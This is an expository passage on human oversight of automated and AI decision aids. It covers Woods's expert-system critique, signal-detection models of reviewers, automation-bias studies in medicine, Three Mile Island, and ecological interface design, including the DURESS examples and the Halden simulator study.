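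Designers of these expert systems concentrate on making the answers correct. They typically leave the user to collect the data and carry out the decision, so the user becomes the interface between the program and the world. The program controls which questions appear and when, and Woods cited earlier human factors research in which this kind of machine control had harmed both the users and the results. When doctors declined to use such programs, developers tended to blame the doctors. One proposal for winning them over was to let them enter the facts they thought important, even if the program didn't use those facts. Woods thought such reluctance very often resulted from a poor fit between the person and the machine.

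Even a user who wanted to follow the program might not know what its answer was. The output was typically a list of possible diagnoses with a confidence value for each. The user had to decide whether to act on the most likely one or on a less likely one that would be more dangerous to miss. The values often only ranked the possibilities, but they looked like measurements, as if the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 meant the same as the gap between 0.6 and 0.4.

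Woods also asked how users would keep the expertise they needed to spot bad answers. Bainbridge had raised the same worry about manual control, and Woods extended it to diagnosis and planning. Some commercial developers had reasons not to help users keep that expertise. Woods had seen them worry that a series of good explanations would reveal enough for competitors to copy the product. Others feared that users who learned to diagnose faults would leave and start competing businesses.

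He quoted an account of software for laying out integrated circuits, which worked on its own but sometimes left five wires unconnected. The engineer then had to finish the layout without knowing why the program had placed anything where it did, and in practice had to rethink the entire problem.

### Responsibility without authority

Woods doubted that the user's authority to overrule the program was real, because the user could only accept or reject an answer and would still be responsible for the outcome. He expected some users to reject every answer and find reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others would accept every answer, because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too serious for them. He called this a responsibility-authority double bind. Someone who refers a problem to a human specialist normally hands over both the decision and the responsibility for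 it, so this conflict does not arise.

*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by Woods and several colleagues, describes how people judge the user in hindsight. They fault users who reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. They are also likely to blame users who rightly distrust an answer but then fail to solve the problem themselves. Calling the output "advice" doesn't change this. During an operation, for example, a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, may show 80 per cent because the patient is in danger or because poor circulation has spoiled the reading. The anaesthetist has to choose between these explanations before anyone knows which is right.

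The same bind can arise without a computer. After the Three Mile Island accident, the managers of one nuclear plant required staff to follow every procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so workers could get into trouble for departing from a procedure or for following one that turned out to be inadequate. According to a study by Larry Hirschhorn, summarised in *Behind Human Error*, the workers developed a "covert work system", which one of them described as doing what the boss wanted instead of what he said. The book describes limited but consistent evidence that organisations cope poorly with surprises when they separate authority from responsibility.

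### Technicians who led and technicians who followed

Woods had argued mostly from principle. Roth, Bennett and Woods's *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987) then followed technicians as they used an expert system to diagnose faulty equipment. The program worked by question and answer, and its designers had assumed that it could find the fault by itself if the technician supplied correct data.

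That assumption failed whenever a session left the expected path. A technician might misread an instruction or enter the wrong value, the equipment might be in an unusual condition, or the program itself might contain a bug. *Behind Human Error* describes the combination of person and program as "very brittle" in these situations. The program had no good way to detect a false premise, so recovery depended on the technician. Technicians who took an active part did better than those who only supplied data, which was their intended role. The active technicians used their knowledge of the equipment to fill gaps in the instructions, worked out what the program's steps were meant to establish, and redirected it when it went wrong.

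The study covers only one program, so it shows how such sessions break down but not how often they do so elsewhere. Smith and Goodman found similar evidence in a 1984 experiment. People assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes with only a list of steps than with text that also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function.

Users would still need this kind of understanding even if the program made fewer errors. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) noted in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that decision aids can be brittle because designers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use them. The person therefore has to catch errors in the situations for which the designers prepared the program least, and they probably prepared the person least for those situations too.

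### How many errors a reviewer catches

Woods observed that very little was known about how well people filter another decision-maker's answers. He suggested measuring this with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people or instruments pick out a signal from noise. Its main advantage is that it separates accuracy from bias. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) pointed out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that it also applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

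Suppose that a reviewer gets some impression of how suspicious each output is. Good outputs produce impressions that vary around an average of 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong outputs produce the same curve, shifted upwards by an amount called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). This is the reviewer's sensitivity. If d′ is 0, wrong outputs look exactly like good ones. The reviewer rejects everything more suspicious than some cut-off k, the response criterion. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

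- share of wrong outputs caught = Φ(d′ − k)
- share of good outputs rejected = Φ(−k)

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1 checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. An unbiased reviewer puts the cut-off halfway between the averages for good and wrong outputs, at 0.5. This reviewer catches Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent, of the errors and rejects Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent, of the good outputs. The table compares this cut-off with others.

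| Reviewer | Cut-off k | Errors caught, of 50 | Good outputs rejected, of 950 | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Unbiased | 0.5 | about 35 | about 290 | 2.3% |
| Rejects only 5% of good outputs | 1.64 | about 13 | about 48 | 3.9% |
| Makes the fewest mistakes in total | 3.44 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 5.0% |

Few organisations would tolerate the unbiased reviewer, who is wrong in about eight of every nine rejections. The reviewer who rejects only 5 per cent of good outputs is easier to work with but misses 37 of the 50 errors.

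The last row follows from a formula for the best cut-off:

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(good outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)]

If both mistakes are equally serious, the expression in square brackets is 950/50, or 19. Its natural logarithm is 2.94, so k is 3.44 and the reviewer should approve almost everything. The unbiased cut-off is best only if a missed error is 19 times as serious as a needless rejection, and the 5 per cent cut-off only if it is about six times as serious. A high approval rate therefore does not prove automation bias. A reviewer who rarely objects may be careless, or may have correctly learned that errors are rare and objections expensive.

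Telling reviewers to be more careful mainly lowers k, so they catch more errors but also reject more good outputs. Catching 45 of the 50 errors while rejecting only 5 per cent of good outputs requires a d′ of about 2.9. Reviewers can reach that only if wrong outputs look more different from good ones, which requires better evidence, more time or more knowledge. The same arithmetic applies to someone approving an AI agent's actions.

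The model treats every output as either right or wrong, although a report can be sound apart from one paragraph. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a version in which an event can belong partly to each category. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as sensitive to the thousandth output as to the first, but research on vigilance gives good reason to doubt this.

### Errors of fairness

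*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using signal detection theory to study the people who oversee AI. It argued that oversight can be effective only if people detect errors reliably, and it counted unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Properties of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity or the criterion, and a researcher who counts only the errors caught cannot tell which of the two has changed.

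Unfairness is harder to fit into the model, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which offers a framework for planning oversight, uses the example of software that evaluates job applicants from recorded interviews. The software may misjudge people when the sound is poor and may discriminate against those whose first language is not English. A reviewer could perhaps notice bad sound in a single recording, but discrimination may appear only when someone compares scores across groups, so the framework includes checks for the overseer at both levels. The paper also warns that the overseer may miss errors if there are many applicants and little time.

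Langer and colleagues propose a way to organise research but report no new measurements of reviewers. Existing measurements disagree. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reviews cases in which people found a system's errors and others in which they relied on it too much. Training overseers or showing them the system's confidence in each output helps in some studies but not consistently.

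### An alarm and a person in series

In many control rooms and cockpits, an automatic monitor decides first and a person looks only when it raises an alarm. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this as two detectors in series. The usual practice was to choose the criterion that gave the alarm alone the best balance between detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance from the alarm and the person together, because the alarm also determines how much work the person has.

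A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 readings come from a real fault and the alarm has a d′ of 2.56. At its unbiased setting, it detects 9 of the faults but also sounds for 99 normal readings, for a total of 108 alarms. The operator has time to investigate only 36 and cannot tell in advance which are real, so finds about 3 faults. At a stricter setting, the same alarm detects only 6 faults but sounds for just 10 normal readings. The operator can now investigate all 16 alarms and finds the 6 detected faults, twice as many as before, even though the alarm itself detects fewer. An operator with time to investigate all 108 alarms would do better with the first setting, because they would find 9 faults.

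In Sorkin and Woods's model, the person and the alarm also watch partly the same noisy data. This matters because a second detector is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Woods similarly distinguished redundant arrangements from diverse ones. A user who solves the whole problem again and compares the result with the program's is redundant. Woods questioned whether this arrangement would be more reliable than one in which the person and the program contribute different kinds of knowledge.

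He concluded that a machine's output is more useful as evidence a person can use to make their own decision than as an answer to accept or reject. But that evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased towards or against a particular finding, even when it is a sensitive detector.

Woods found support for this in James Alty and Mike Coombs's studies of a university computer advisory service. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser asked for some facts, thought and announced a solution, often to a problem that only resembled the person's own. In the better ones, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Some researchers were already building programs that waited for a doctor's plan and then criticised it, for instance by pointing out side effects or a missing precondition. This approach keeps the doctor in practice at making plans. It also means that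 the program's errors start as mistaken objections instead of mistaken plans.

### Doctors shown wrong suggestions

Medicine has produced some of the most direct tests of whether people catch a system's errors, because researchers can show doctors a wrong suggestion without putting a patient at risk. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

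When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent.

In the model's terms, a right rating despite a wrong suggestion is roughly a caught error, and a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion is roughly a needless rejection. On this basis, d′ is about 0 for the least experienced group, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the most experienced. These values are minimums, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating. Even so, assuming that a reviewer has a d′ of 1 does not seem pessimistic. Experience helped considerably, as Woods had supposed, but the most experienced group had only five people. Also, almost a third of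 the suggestions after the first 10 were wrong, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

Woods had also asked whether explanations would help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the 457 clinicians got 73 per cent of the diagnoses right. Suggestions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while suggestions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance.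 This result concerns one type of explanation, and clinicians may need training to interpret such images.

### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

In both experiments the doctors brought skills that they had acquired without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues asked whether such skills last in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible growths on screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

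Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised on thousands of patients, and the drop in the detection rate has other possible explanations. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas. Examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate. If dependence on the software were the only cause, the rate should have been at least as high as before when doctors were using it, so something else had probably changed as well.

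The detection rate does not show whether the doctors became worse at seeing growths or began to search less thoroughly because they were used to the software pointing them out. Practice without the software would be the natural remedy for a loss of skill, while a change of routine might be enough to make the search thorough again.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Woods warned that a person and a program together might do only as well as the program alone, or even worse. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that a different division of work can do better than the existing human one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

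Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to one of two kinds of screening, and they analyzed results for 105,915 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is the standard method. In the other group, software first scored each examination for the risk of cancer. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, two radiologists then read the examinations with the highest scores and one read the rest, and the software also helped them detect cancers. Radiologists decided in every case whether to call the woman back for more tests.

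Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for standard double reading, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer received a negative result. The radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so in signal detection terms their sensitivity increased and they were not just applying a more lenient criterion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed a 44 per cent reduction in readings.

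Errors that the software and the radiologist both make are the hardest to see in such a system, because nothing at the screening reveals them. The trial therefore followed the women for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show what it set out to show, that AI-supported screening was not worse.

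This was probably partly because the work was divided differently than it was with Woods's consultant. The radiologists looked at every examination themselves, as they had trained to do, rather than collecting data for the software or waiting for its diagnosis. They were responsible for the decision and had the authority to make it. The software's marks could still mislead them, as wrong suggestions misled Dratsch's radiologists, but a mark on an image leaves the reader with more to decide than a finished rating does.

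The software also directed the radiologists' time to the women most likely to have cancer. Suppose that 6 of 1,000 women have cancer and that 5 of them are among the 100 women with the highest scores. The odds against cancer are then 19 to 1 in that group, compared with 166 to 1 among all the women and 899 to 1 among the rest. The formula for the best cut-off implies that a radiologist should need much less evidence to call back a woman from the high-scoring group, and it makes sense to use the second reading for that group. Sorkin and Woods had recommended setting an automatic monitor with the person's workload in mind, and the trial's designers did something similar when they chose which scores would lead to a second reading.

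The software may also have made different mistakes from the radiologists. Two radiologists have similar training and are likely to overlook some of the same tumours, so double reading is partly redundant. Software trained on a large collection of images could provide a more independent reading.

The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show how much each of these features contributed. That would require a trial that gave some radiologists the scores without the marks, and others the marks without the scores. The results also come from one country's screening programme and from radiologists who had learned to read mammograms without AI. Radiologists who start their careers under the new arrangement may get less practice, because there are 44 per cent fewer readings to share, and the trial was too short to show whether they will read as well.

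## Ecological interface design: showing operators the constraints of the plant

Unlike a radiologist, who can check a program's marks against the mammogram, the operators of a nuclear reactor cannot look at the water that cools the core. They depend on what the control room's designers chose to measure and display. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the control room display misled the operators about a valve, and a minor fault grew into a serious accident.

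The valve at Three Mile Island sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. It opened as it should when the pressure rose, but it stuck open when the pressure fell, and water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's lamp in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had moved. The lamp had been installed after an incident a year earlier in which the valve had also stuck open.

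*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an online history by the local watchdog group TMIA, reports that about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of what the cooling system held. According to BTW Media, operators closed a second valve behind the first only after about two hours and 22 minutes. There were other signs of a leak before then. The drain pipe was unusually hot, radiation was rising in the reactor building, water was collecting at the bottom, and the pressure was falling. But no instrument combined these signs, and operators had to pick them out from many panels of coloured lights. Alarms went off many times an hour even on ordinary days, so operators learned little from one more. Closed valves were also blocking the emergency supply of water to the steam generators. Two lamps showed this, one of them hidden under a yellow maintenance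 tag, and the operator who checked that the pumps were running noticed neither.

The operators also relied on a rule of thumb, judging how much water the whole circuit held from the level in the pressurizer. This works as long as the circuit contains only liquid. Once some of the water had boiled, steam took up part of the space and the level no longer showed how much water was left. The operators cut back the pumps that were injecting more water because they thought they had plenty. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

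### Designing for events that nobody foresaw

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) were most concerned about events that surprise operators and designers alike. Practice prepares operators for everyday events, and designers can supply procedures for rare events that they have foreseen. But Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that control room displays designed around a list of possible accidents cannot help operators diagnose an accident missing from the list. Reviews at Risø of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents had traced the errors behind them to unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have.

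Ecological interface design is based on a description of the plant when it works. A working plant obeys many constraints, which are relationships between its variables that follow from physical laws, the plant's purpose and the way engineers built it. For example, if water enters a tank faster than it leaves, the level must rise. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints, so an operator who can see all of them can detect a fault that nobody has ever described. The display must include every variable in each constraint, because no one knows in advance which constraint will break.

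Conventional control rooms gave each sensor its own indicator and left the operator to work out how the readings were related. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates this with an imagined person who ties a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms. The person cannot see the shoe and relies on 15 meters that show the three coordinates of the shoe, each lace and each arm. The meters provide all the data, but a snapped lace would be very hard to notice.

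Vicente and Rasmussen called their method ecological interface design, after the psychologist James Gibson's ecological approach to perception. Gibson had argued that people directly see what their surroundings allow them to do, such as whether they can sit on something, without first measuring and calculating. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted a display that let operators see a plant's possibilities and limits in the same way.

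Designers first analyze the plant, then fit the display to Rasmussen's levels of skills, rules and knowledge. For skills, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a valve's setting. For rules, each visual cue should correspond to one constraint, so that a familiar cue cannot mean something different in an unusual situation, as the pressurizer level did. For knowledge, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, which gives operators a model of the plant to reason with. The aim is to let operators rely on perception when the task allows it and to support them when they have to reason.

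### Five levels of one small plant

Vicente and Rasmussen developed their example on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), in which two streams of water can each feed either of two heated reservoirs. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting outside users' demand for water from each. The system is far simpler than a power station, but it has delays, and adjusting the supply to one reservoir can disturb the other.

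The abstraction hierarchy describes the same plant at five levels. The table shows the levels used for process plants and the effect of a leak in one reservoir at each level.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS | Effect of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Water at the right temperature and in the amounts demanded | Eventually, a failure to meet demand |
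| Abstract function | Flows that obey basic laws | Mass and energy entering, stored and leaving | Stored mass and energy fall without a visible reason |
| Generalised function | Standard jobs that produce those flows | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water | Storage no longer works properly |
| Physical function | Components, settings and connections | Valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs | One reservoir no longer holds water, though every setting is correct |
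| Physical form | Appearance and position | The layout of tanks and pipes | A crack in a particular place |

Each level of the hierarchy is the purpose of the level below it and the means of achieving the level above. A heater supplies heat, which the plant needs to keep its energy in balance at the required temperature. Faults spread upwards from the physical parts, but an operator looking for the cause can start at the top and work down, ignoring everything unrelated to the goal that is not being met. Similarly, a technician who finds that a television's power supply has failed examines only the parts connected to it. Vicente and Rasmussen cited studies in which electronics technicians, programmers and nuclear operators reasoned in ways that fit such a hierarchy.

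The hierarchy describes only what is possible, not a sequence of actions, so operators can choose how to do each job. A designer who starts from a task analysis typically finds one way to do each job and builds the display around it, which can hinder other methods.

### A leak in one reservoir

The constraints at the level of abstract function are equations. If *M* is the mass of water in a reservoir, *E* its energy and *T* its temperature, then:

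- dM/dt = W_in − W_out
- dE/dt = c·W_in·T_in + Q − c·W_out·T
- T = E ÷ (c·M)

*W_in* and *W_out* are the flows in and out, *T_in* is the temperature of the incoming water, *Q* is the heater's power and *c* is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 4.2 kilojoules.

Suppose that the warmer reservoir holds 600 kilograms at 40 °C. Water at 10 °C flows in at 6 kilograms a second, and users draw off the same amount. To keep the temperature steady, the heater has to supply 6 × 4.2 × 30 = 756 kilowatts. The reservoir then starts to leak 2 kilograms a second. With energy counted from 0 °C, the readings change as follows:

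| Reading | Before the leak | One minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Water flowing in | 6 kg/s | 6 kg/s |
| Water drawn off by users | 6 kg/s | 6 kg/s |
| Water stored | 600 kg | 480 kg |
| Energy supplied by water and heater | 1,008 kW | 1,008 kW |
| Energy leaving with the users' water | 1,008 kW | 1,008 kW |
| Energy stored | 100,800 kJ | 80,640 kJ |
| Temperature | 40 °C | 40 °C |

The temperature does not change, because the leak removes water and energy in the same proportion. Users still get all the water they want, so both of the operator's goals appear to be met. But the reservoir will be empty after five minutes, and heating an empty reservoir damages it.

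On the ecological display, a funnel-shaped graphic represents the mass balance. Its top width shows the inflow, its bottom width shows the outflow, and a line joins the two. If the top is wider, the line slopes and the level should rise. In this example the widths are equal and the line is vertical, so the level should stay constant, but the operator can see it falling. The energy graphic next to it shows the same mismatch. The size of the mismatch gives the size of the leak, since inflow minus outflow minus the change in storage is 6 − 6 − (−2), or 2 kilograms a second.

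The conventional display that Vicente and Rasmussen used for comparison showed the component settings and the variables the operator had to control. An operator who noticed a falling level would have to work out from the valve and pump settings how much water should be arriving, subtract the outflow, and compare the result with how fast the level had changed. Few people would do this unless they already suspected a leak.

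The ecological display also shows a command separately from its effect. If a valve is blocked, its setting still reads open, but the flow shown next to it drops to zero. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed only the command.

A computer could do the subtraction and sound an alarm, and control engineers were already building systems that compared a plant with a mathematical model of it. Vicente and Rasmussen instead left detection and diagnosis to the operator. For a balance this simple, an alarm would probably be more reliable than a person watching a funnel. The display is more useful after the alarm, when the operator has to work out what has happened and which of the remaining pumps and valves could help.

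### Experiments with experts and novices

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, ran an experiment comparing a display based on the abstraction hierarchy with another kind, having found no earlier experiment that did so. Experts in the physics of heat and flow and a group of novices watched DURESS on two displays, one showing only physical information and the other adding the functional levels. After 25 to 30 seconds, they had to diagnose what was happening and recall the final values. The plant sometimes worked normally, sometimes had a fault, and sometimes behaved randomly, in ways that broke the laws of physics. Participants had no training in diagnosis and were not told whether their answers were right.

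The functional information improved diagnosis, but mainly among experts. Participants who remembered the functional variables accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, while memory for the physical variables made no significant difference. Clearer graphics alone do not explain the ecological display's advantage in recall, because participants remembered much less during random events even though the display looked equally attractive.

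The participants only watched, so the experiment could not show how well they would run the plant. The ecological display also showed everything on the other display plus extra information, so the result mainly supports including that information. In 1990 Vicente and Rasmussen had written that designers should evaluate a display's content by analysis and use experiments only to choose its form. The experiment was useful partly because it tested content anyway.

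The study's other weakness was that the novices had almost no practice. Vicente and Rasmussen planned a longer study in which novices would control DURESS extensively with one of the two displays, to find out how their skills and strategies developed and how they coped with abnormal events. Those findings would matter more for a real plant than novices' first reactions to a display, since plant operators use the same display for years.

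Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995), in *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, reported two experiments on diagnosis. One compared the same two kinds of display, and the results again favoured the functional information, with some evidence that people needed theoretical expertise to benefit fully. The other examined how people searched the ecological display. Those who diagnosed well tended to start at a high level and work down to the details, as the theory predicted. The order of search may not have caused their success, because people who understand a plant may both search it that way and diagnose it well. Previous experience with DURESS predicted performance more reliably than the other background factors the researchers examined.

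### Licensed operators in a reactor simulator

Results from students diagnosing a pair of tanks are weak evidence about reactor crews, so Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the method on a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The six crews came from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, and *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* reports only the turbine operators' results.

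Every crew used three kinds of display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's wall panels. The advanced one kept the same diagrams and added graphics and small trend charts that plant experts had chosen. The ecological one followed the full method. With each display, a crew worked through one scenario that plant procedures could resolve and one that they could not. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the problem for 30 to 40 minutes. An expert watched and awarded points for actions that other specialists had listed in advance as the best response.

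Averaged over all conditions, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41). But turbine operators did markedly better with the ecological display than with either alternative in one situation, when they were monitoring before the first alarm and procedures did not cover the coming fault. This statistical interaction was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. For familiar faults, operators did about equally well with all the displays.

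The theory predicted a benefit at roughly this point, and noticing a problem before the first alarm gives a crew more time. The theory also predicted that ecological displays would help people solve an unfamiliar problem once it had begun, but the researchers found no such advantage. The display apparently helped operators see that something was wrong but not decide what to do about it.

The evidence is also thin. The advantage rests on one short monitoring period for each of six people, scored by an expert who could presumably see which display they were using. The crews had spent years with conventional displays and had only about seven hours of training for the experiment, which may have lowered their scores with the new display. Lau and colleagues also statistically adjusted the scores for workload. This measures problem solving more directly, but it hides some of the benefit if a display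 helps people partly by making their work easier.

The overall record is much better than this one study suggests. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed three decades of research and judged the method "remarkably successful" at improving performance where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. Both had helped develop the method, so they were not neutral, and most of the research they could draw on came from laboratories. In 2008, Lau and colleagues wrote that studies representative of nuclear work were scarce and that the industry had been slow to adopt the method.

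### When the readings are wrong

An ecological display depends on accurate sensors. In the DURESS example, suppose there is no leak but the inflow meter reads 6 kilograms a second when only 4 are arriving. The level falls just as it would with the leak. An operator can tell the two faults apart by also checking the energy balance. A leak leaves the temperature at 40 °C, but when the meter is wrong, the temperature rises by about 5 °C in the first minute because the heater has less cold water to warm.

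The display cannot always distinguish a faulty meter from a leak. If the outflow meter reads 6 kilograms a second while 8 are leaving, the display shows the same readings as it would with a leak, so someone has to check the meter or look for water on the floor. A display that turns one wrong reading into a clear picture of a leak might even make the operator too confident, although a single-sensor panel would contain the same wrong reading.

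Vicente and Rasmussen recognised that measurements are always noisy, so no balance closes exactly, and that research had yet to establish how well operators cope with this. Engineers also cannot measure some higher-level variables directly, though they can sometimes calculate them from others. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote that "you have to trust the designer", since designers may not know about a constraint, and rearranging the existing meters will not display something that nobody thought to measure.

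This trust can be dangerous because people tend to assume a display is complete. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a study in which people did worse on a management decision with a deliberately incomplete diagram of the problem than with no diagram. A good ecological display may therefore leave operators less prepared for a fault outside its model. Vicente and Rasmussen answered that mass and energy are conserved in every accident, so these constraints stay useful even when the cause is new. That is a good answer for a power plant, but it applies only to systems governed by such laws.

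### Work without conservation laws

In a flexible manufacturing system, computers route different products through the same machines. Physical laws govern the machines but don't determine which order should go first. Mitchell and Miller had developed another way to design displays and applied it to such a system. Their model broke the operator's job down into functions, tasks and actions, so that a computer could select the data relevant to the current task. Vicente and Rasmussen thought this approach suited predictable work, while their own suited work in which unforeseen events were the main danger.

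In principle, the abstraction hierarchy can include any constraint that designers can describe, including company policies and legal rules. Unlike the conservation of mass, however, some of these rules can be suspended, as when a manager overrides order priorities to help an important customer. If a display shows a late order as a broken constraint, the operator still has to find out whether the cause is a fault or somebody's decision. Early designers tried the method on library searches, and users liked the result, but Bennett and Flach found in 2019 that researchers had largely ignored work driven by people's intentions, such as information retrieval.

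Vehicles are an intermediate case, because physics limits how they move but the people in charge decide where they go. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reports that airline crews do little fault diagnosis. After a failure they reconfigure the aircraft if necessary, manage what still works and find somewhere to land, leaving the repair to mechanics. Designers have therefore used the method mainly to help pilots plan their movements. One display draws the steepest climb an aircraft can sustain over a picture of the terrain ahead, so the pilot can see whether the aircraft will clear a mountain. The designers also had to choose a time span, because avoiding terrain takes seconds to minutes and managing a route can take hours. In 2018 no ecological display yet covered the whole range.

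### The cost of the analysis

Many of these applications look nothing alike. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by one of the method's developers, explains that its title question has no answer because the method is a process for exploring a kind of work, not a style of display. Vicente and Rasmussen likewise said that they were not offering a cookbook. A company therefore cannot buy the funnel graphic and use it for a different plant. Someone has to analyse the new plant, find its constraints, decide how to draw them and test the drawing on operators.

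This work is easiest to justify for a reactor that will run for decades and could injure many people. Even in such industries, replacing displays is difficult. Van Paassen and colleagues note that aviation has standardised both its instruments and the training pilots need to use them, so a new display has to start as an addition to the old ones. This gives pilots more to look at, and the new display must also match the instruments they already use. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) discussed usability concerns that arose as the method spread beyond process control. They expected the label "ecological" to matter less over time than the general aim of supporting productive thinking.

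### The operator behind the display

Ecological interface design has its own model of the operator, which is partly realistic in that it does not assume people constantly reason about thermodynamics. Vicente and Rasmussen cited an experiment by Hollnagel in which even control engineers tended to treat a process as if it were built the way the display was drawn. With most conventional displays, this habit leads to mistakes. Vicente and Rasmussen tried to make it safe, so that an operator who only responded to the picture would often act as if they had reasoned carefully.

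In other respects, Vicente and Rasmussen's operator is close to the idealised user. They designed for rigorously trained people who worked with the interface every day, and in the first experiments the people who benefited most already understood the physics. Such displays might help much less in a plant that hires people with little theoretical education, unless the plant also teaches them what the funnels mean. Vicente and Rasmussen expected that operators would still need training.

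They also noted that displaying information does not guarantee that anyone will attend to it, as the lamp under the maintenance tag had shown. The Halden crews knew they were in an experiment and had to monitor for at most ten minutes before the first alarm, well within the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge reported. The study does not show whether an operator would notice a crooked funnel six hours into a quiet night shift.

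### Drawing a hierarchy for an AI system

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that most relevant interface research concerns AI-assisted decisions and tries to give users a sufficient understanding of the AI system. Vicente and Rasmussen would instead start from the work the user does. Some recent proposals apply their abstraction hierarchy to the AI itself.

In the master's thesis *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, Obolonkova (2025) applies this approach to models that analyse text. The framework connects a model's features and coefficients to higher-level functions, so that people can reason about the model's behaviour at several levels and check whether it treats groups fairly. A model with coefficients suits this approach well because each coefficient gives the weight of one feature.

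Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, proposes ecological displays for AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. Instead of a progress bar, the user would see a live map with four levels: what the user wants at the top, then the agent's plan, the tools it is using, and the data and code. At certain checkpoints, the agent would have to submit its interpretation of the sub-goals for approval before acting. Simões-Marques expects this to help users notice early when an agent drifts from their intention.

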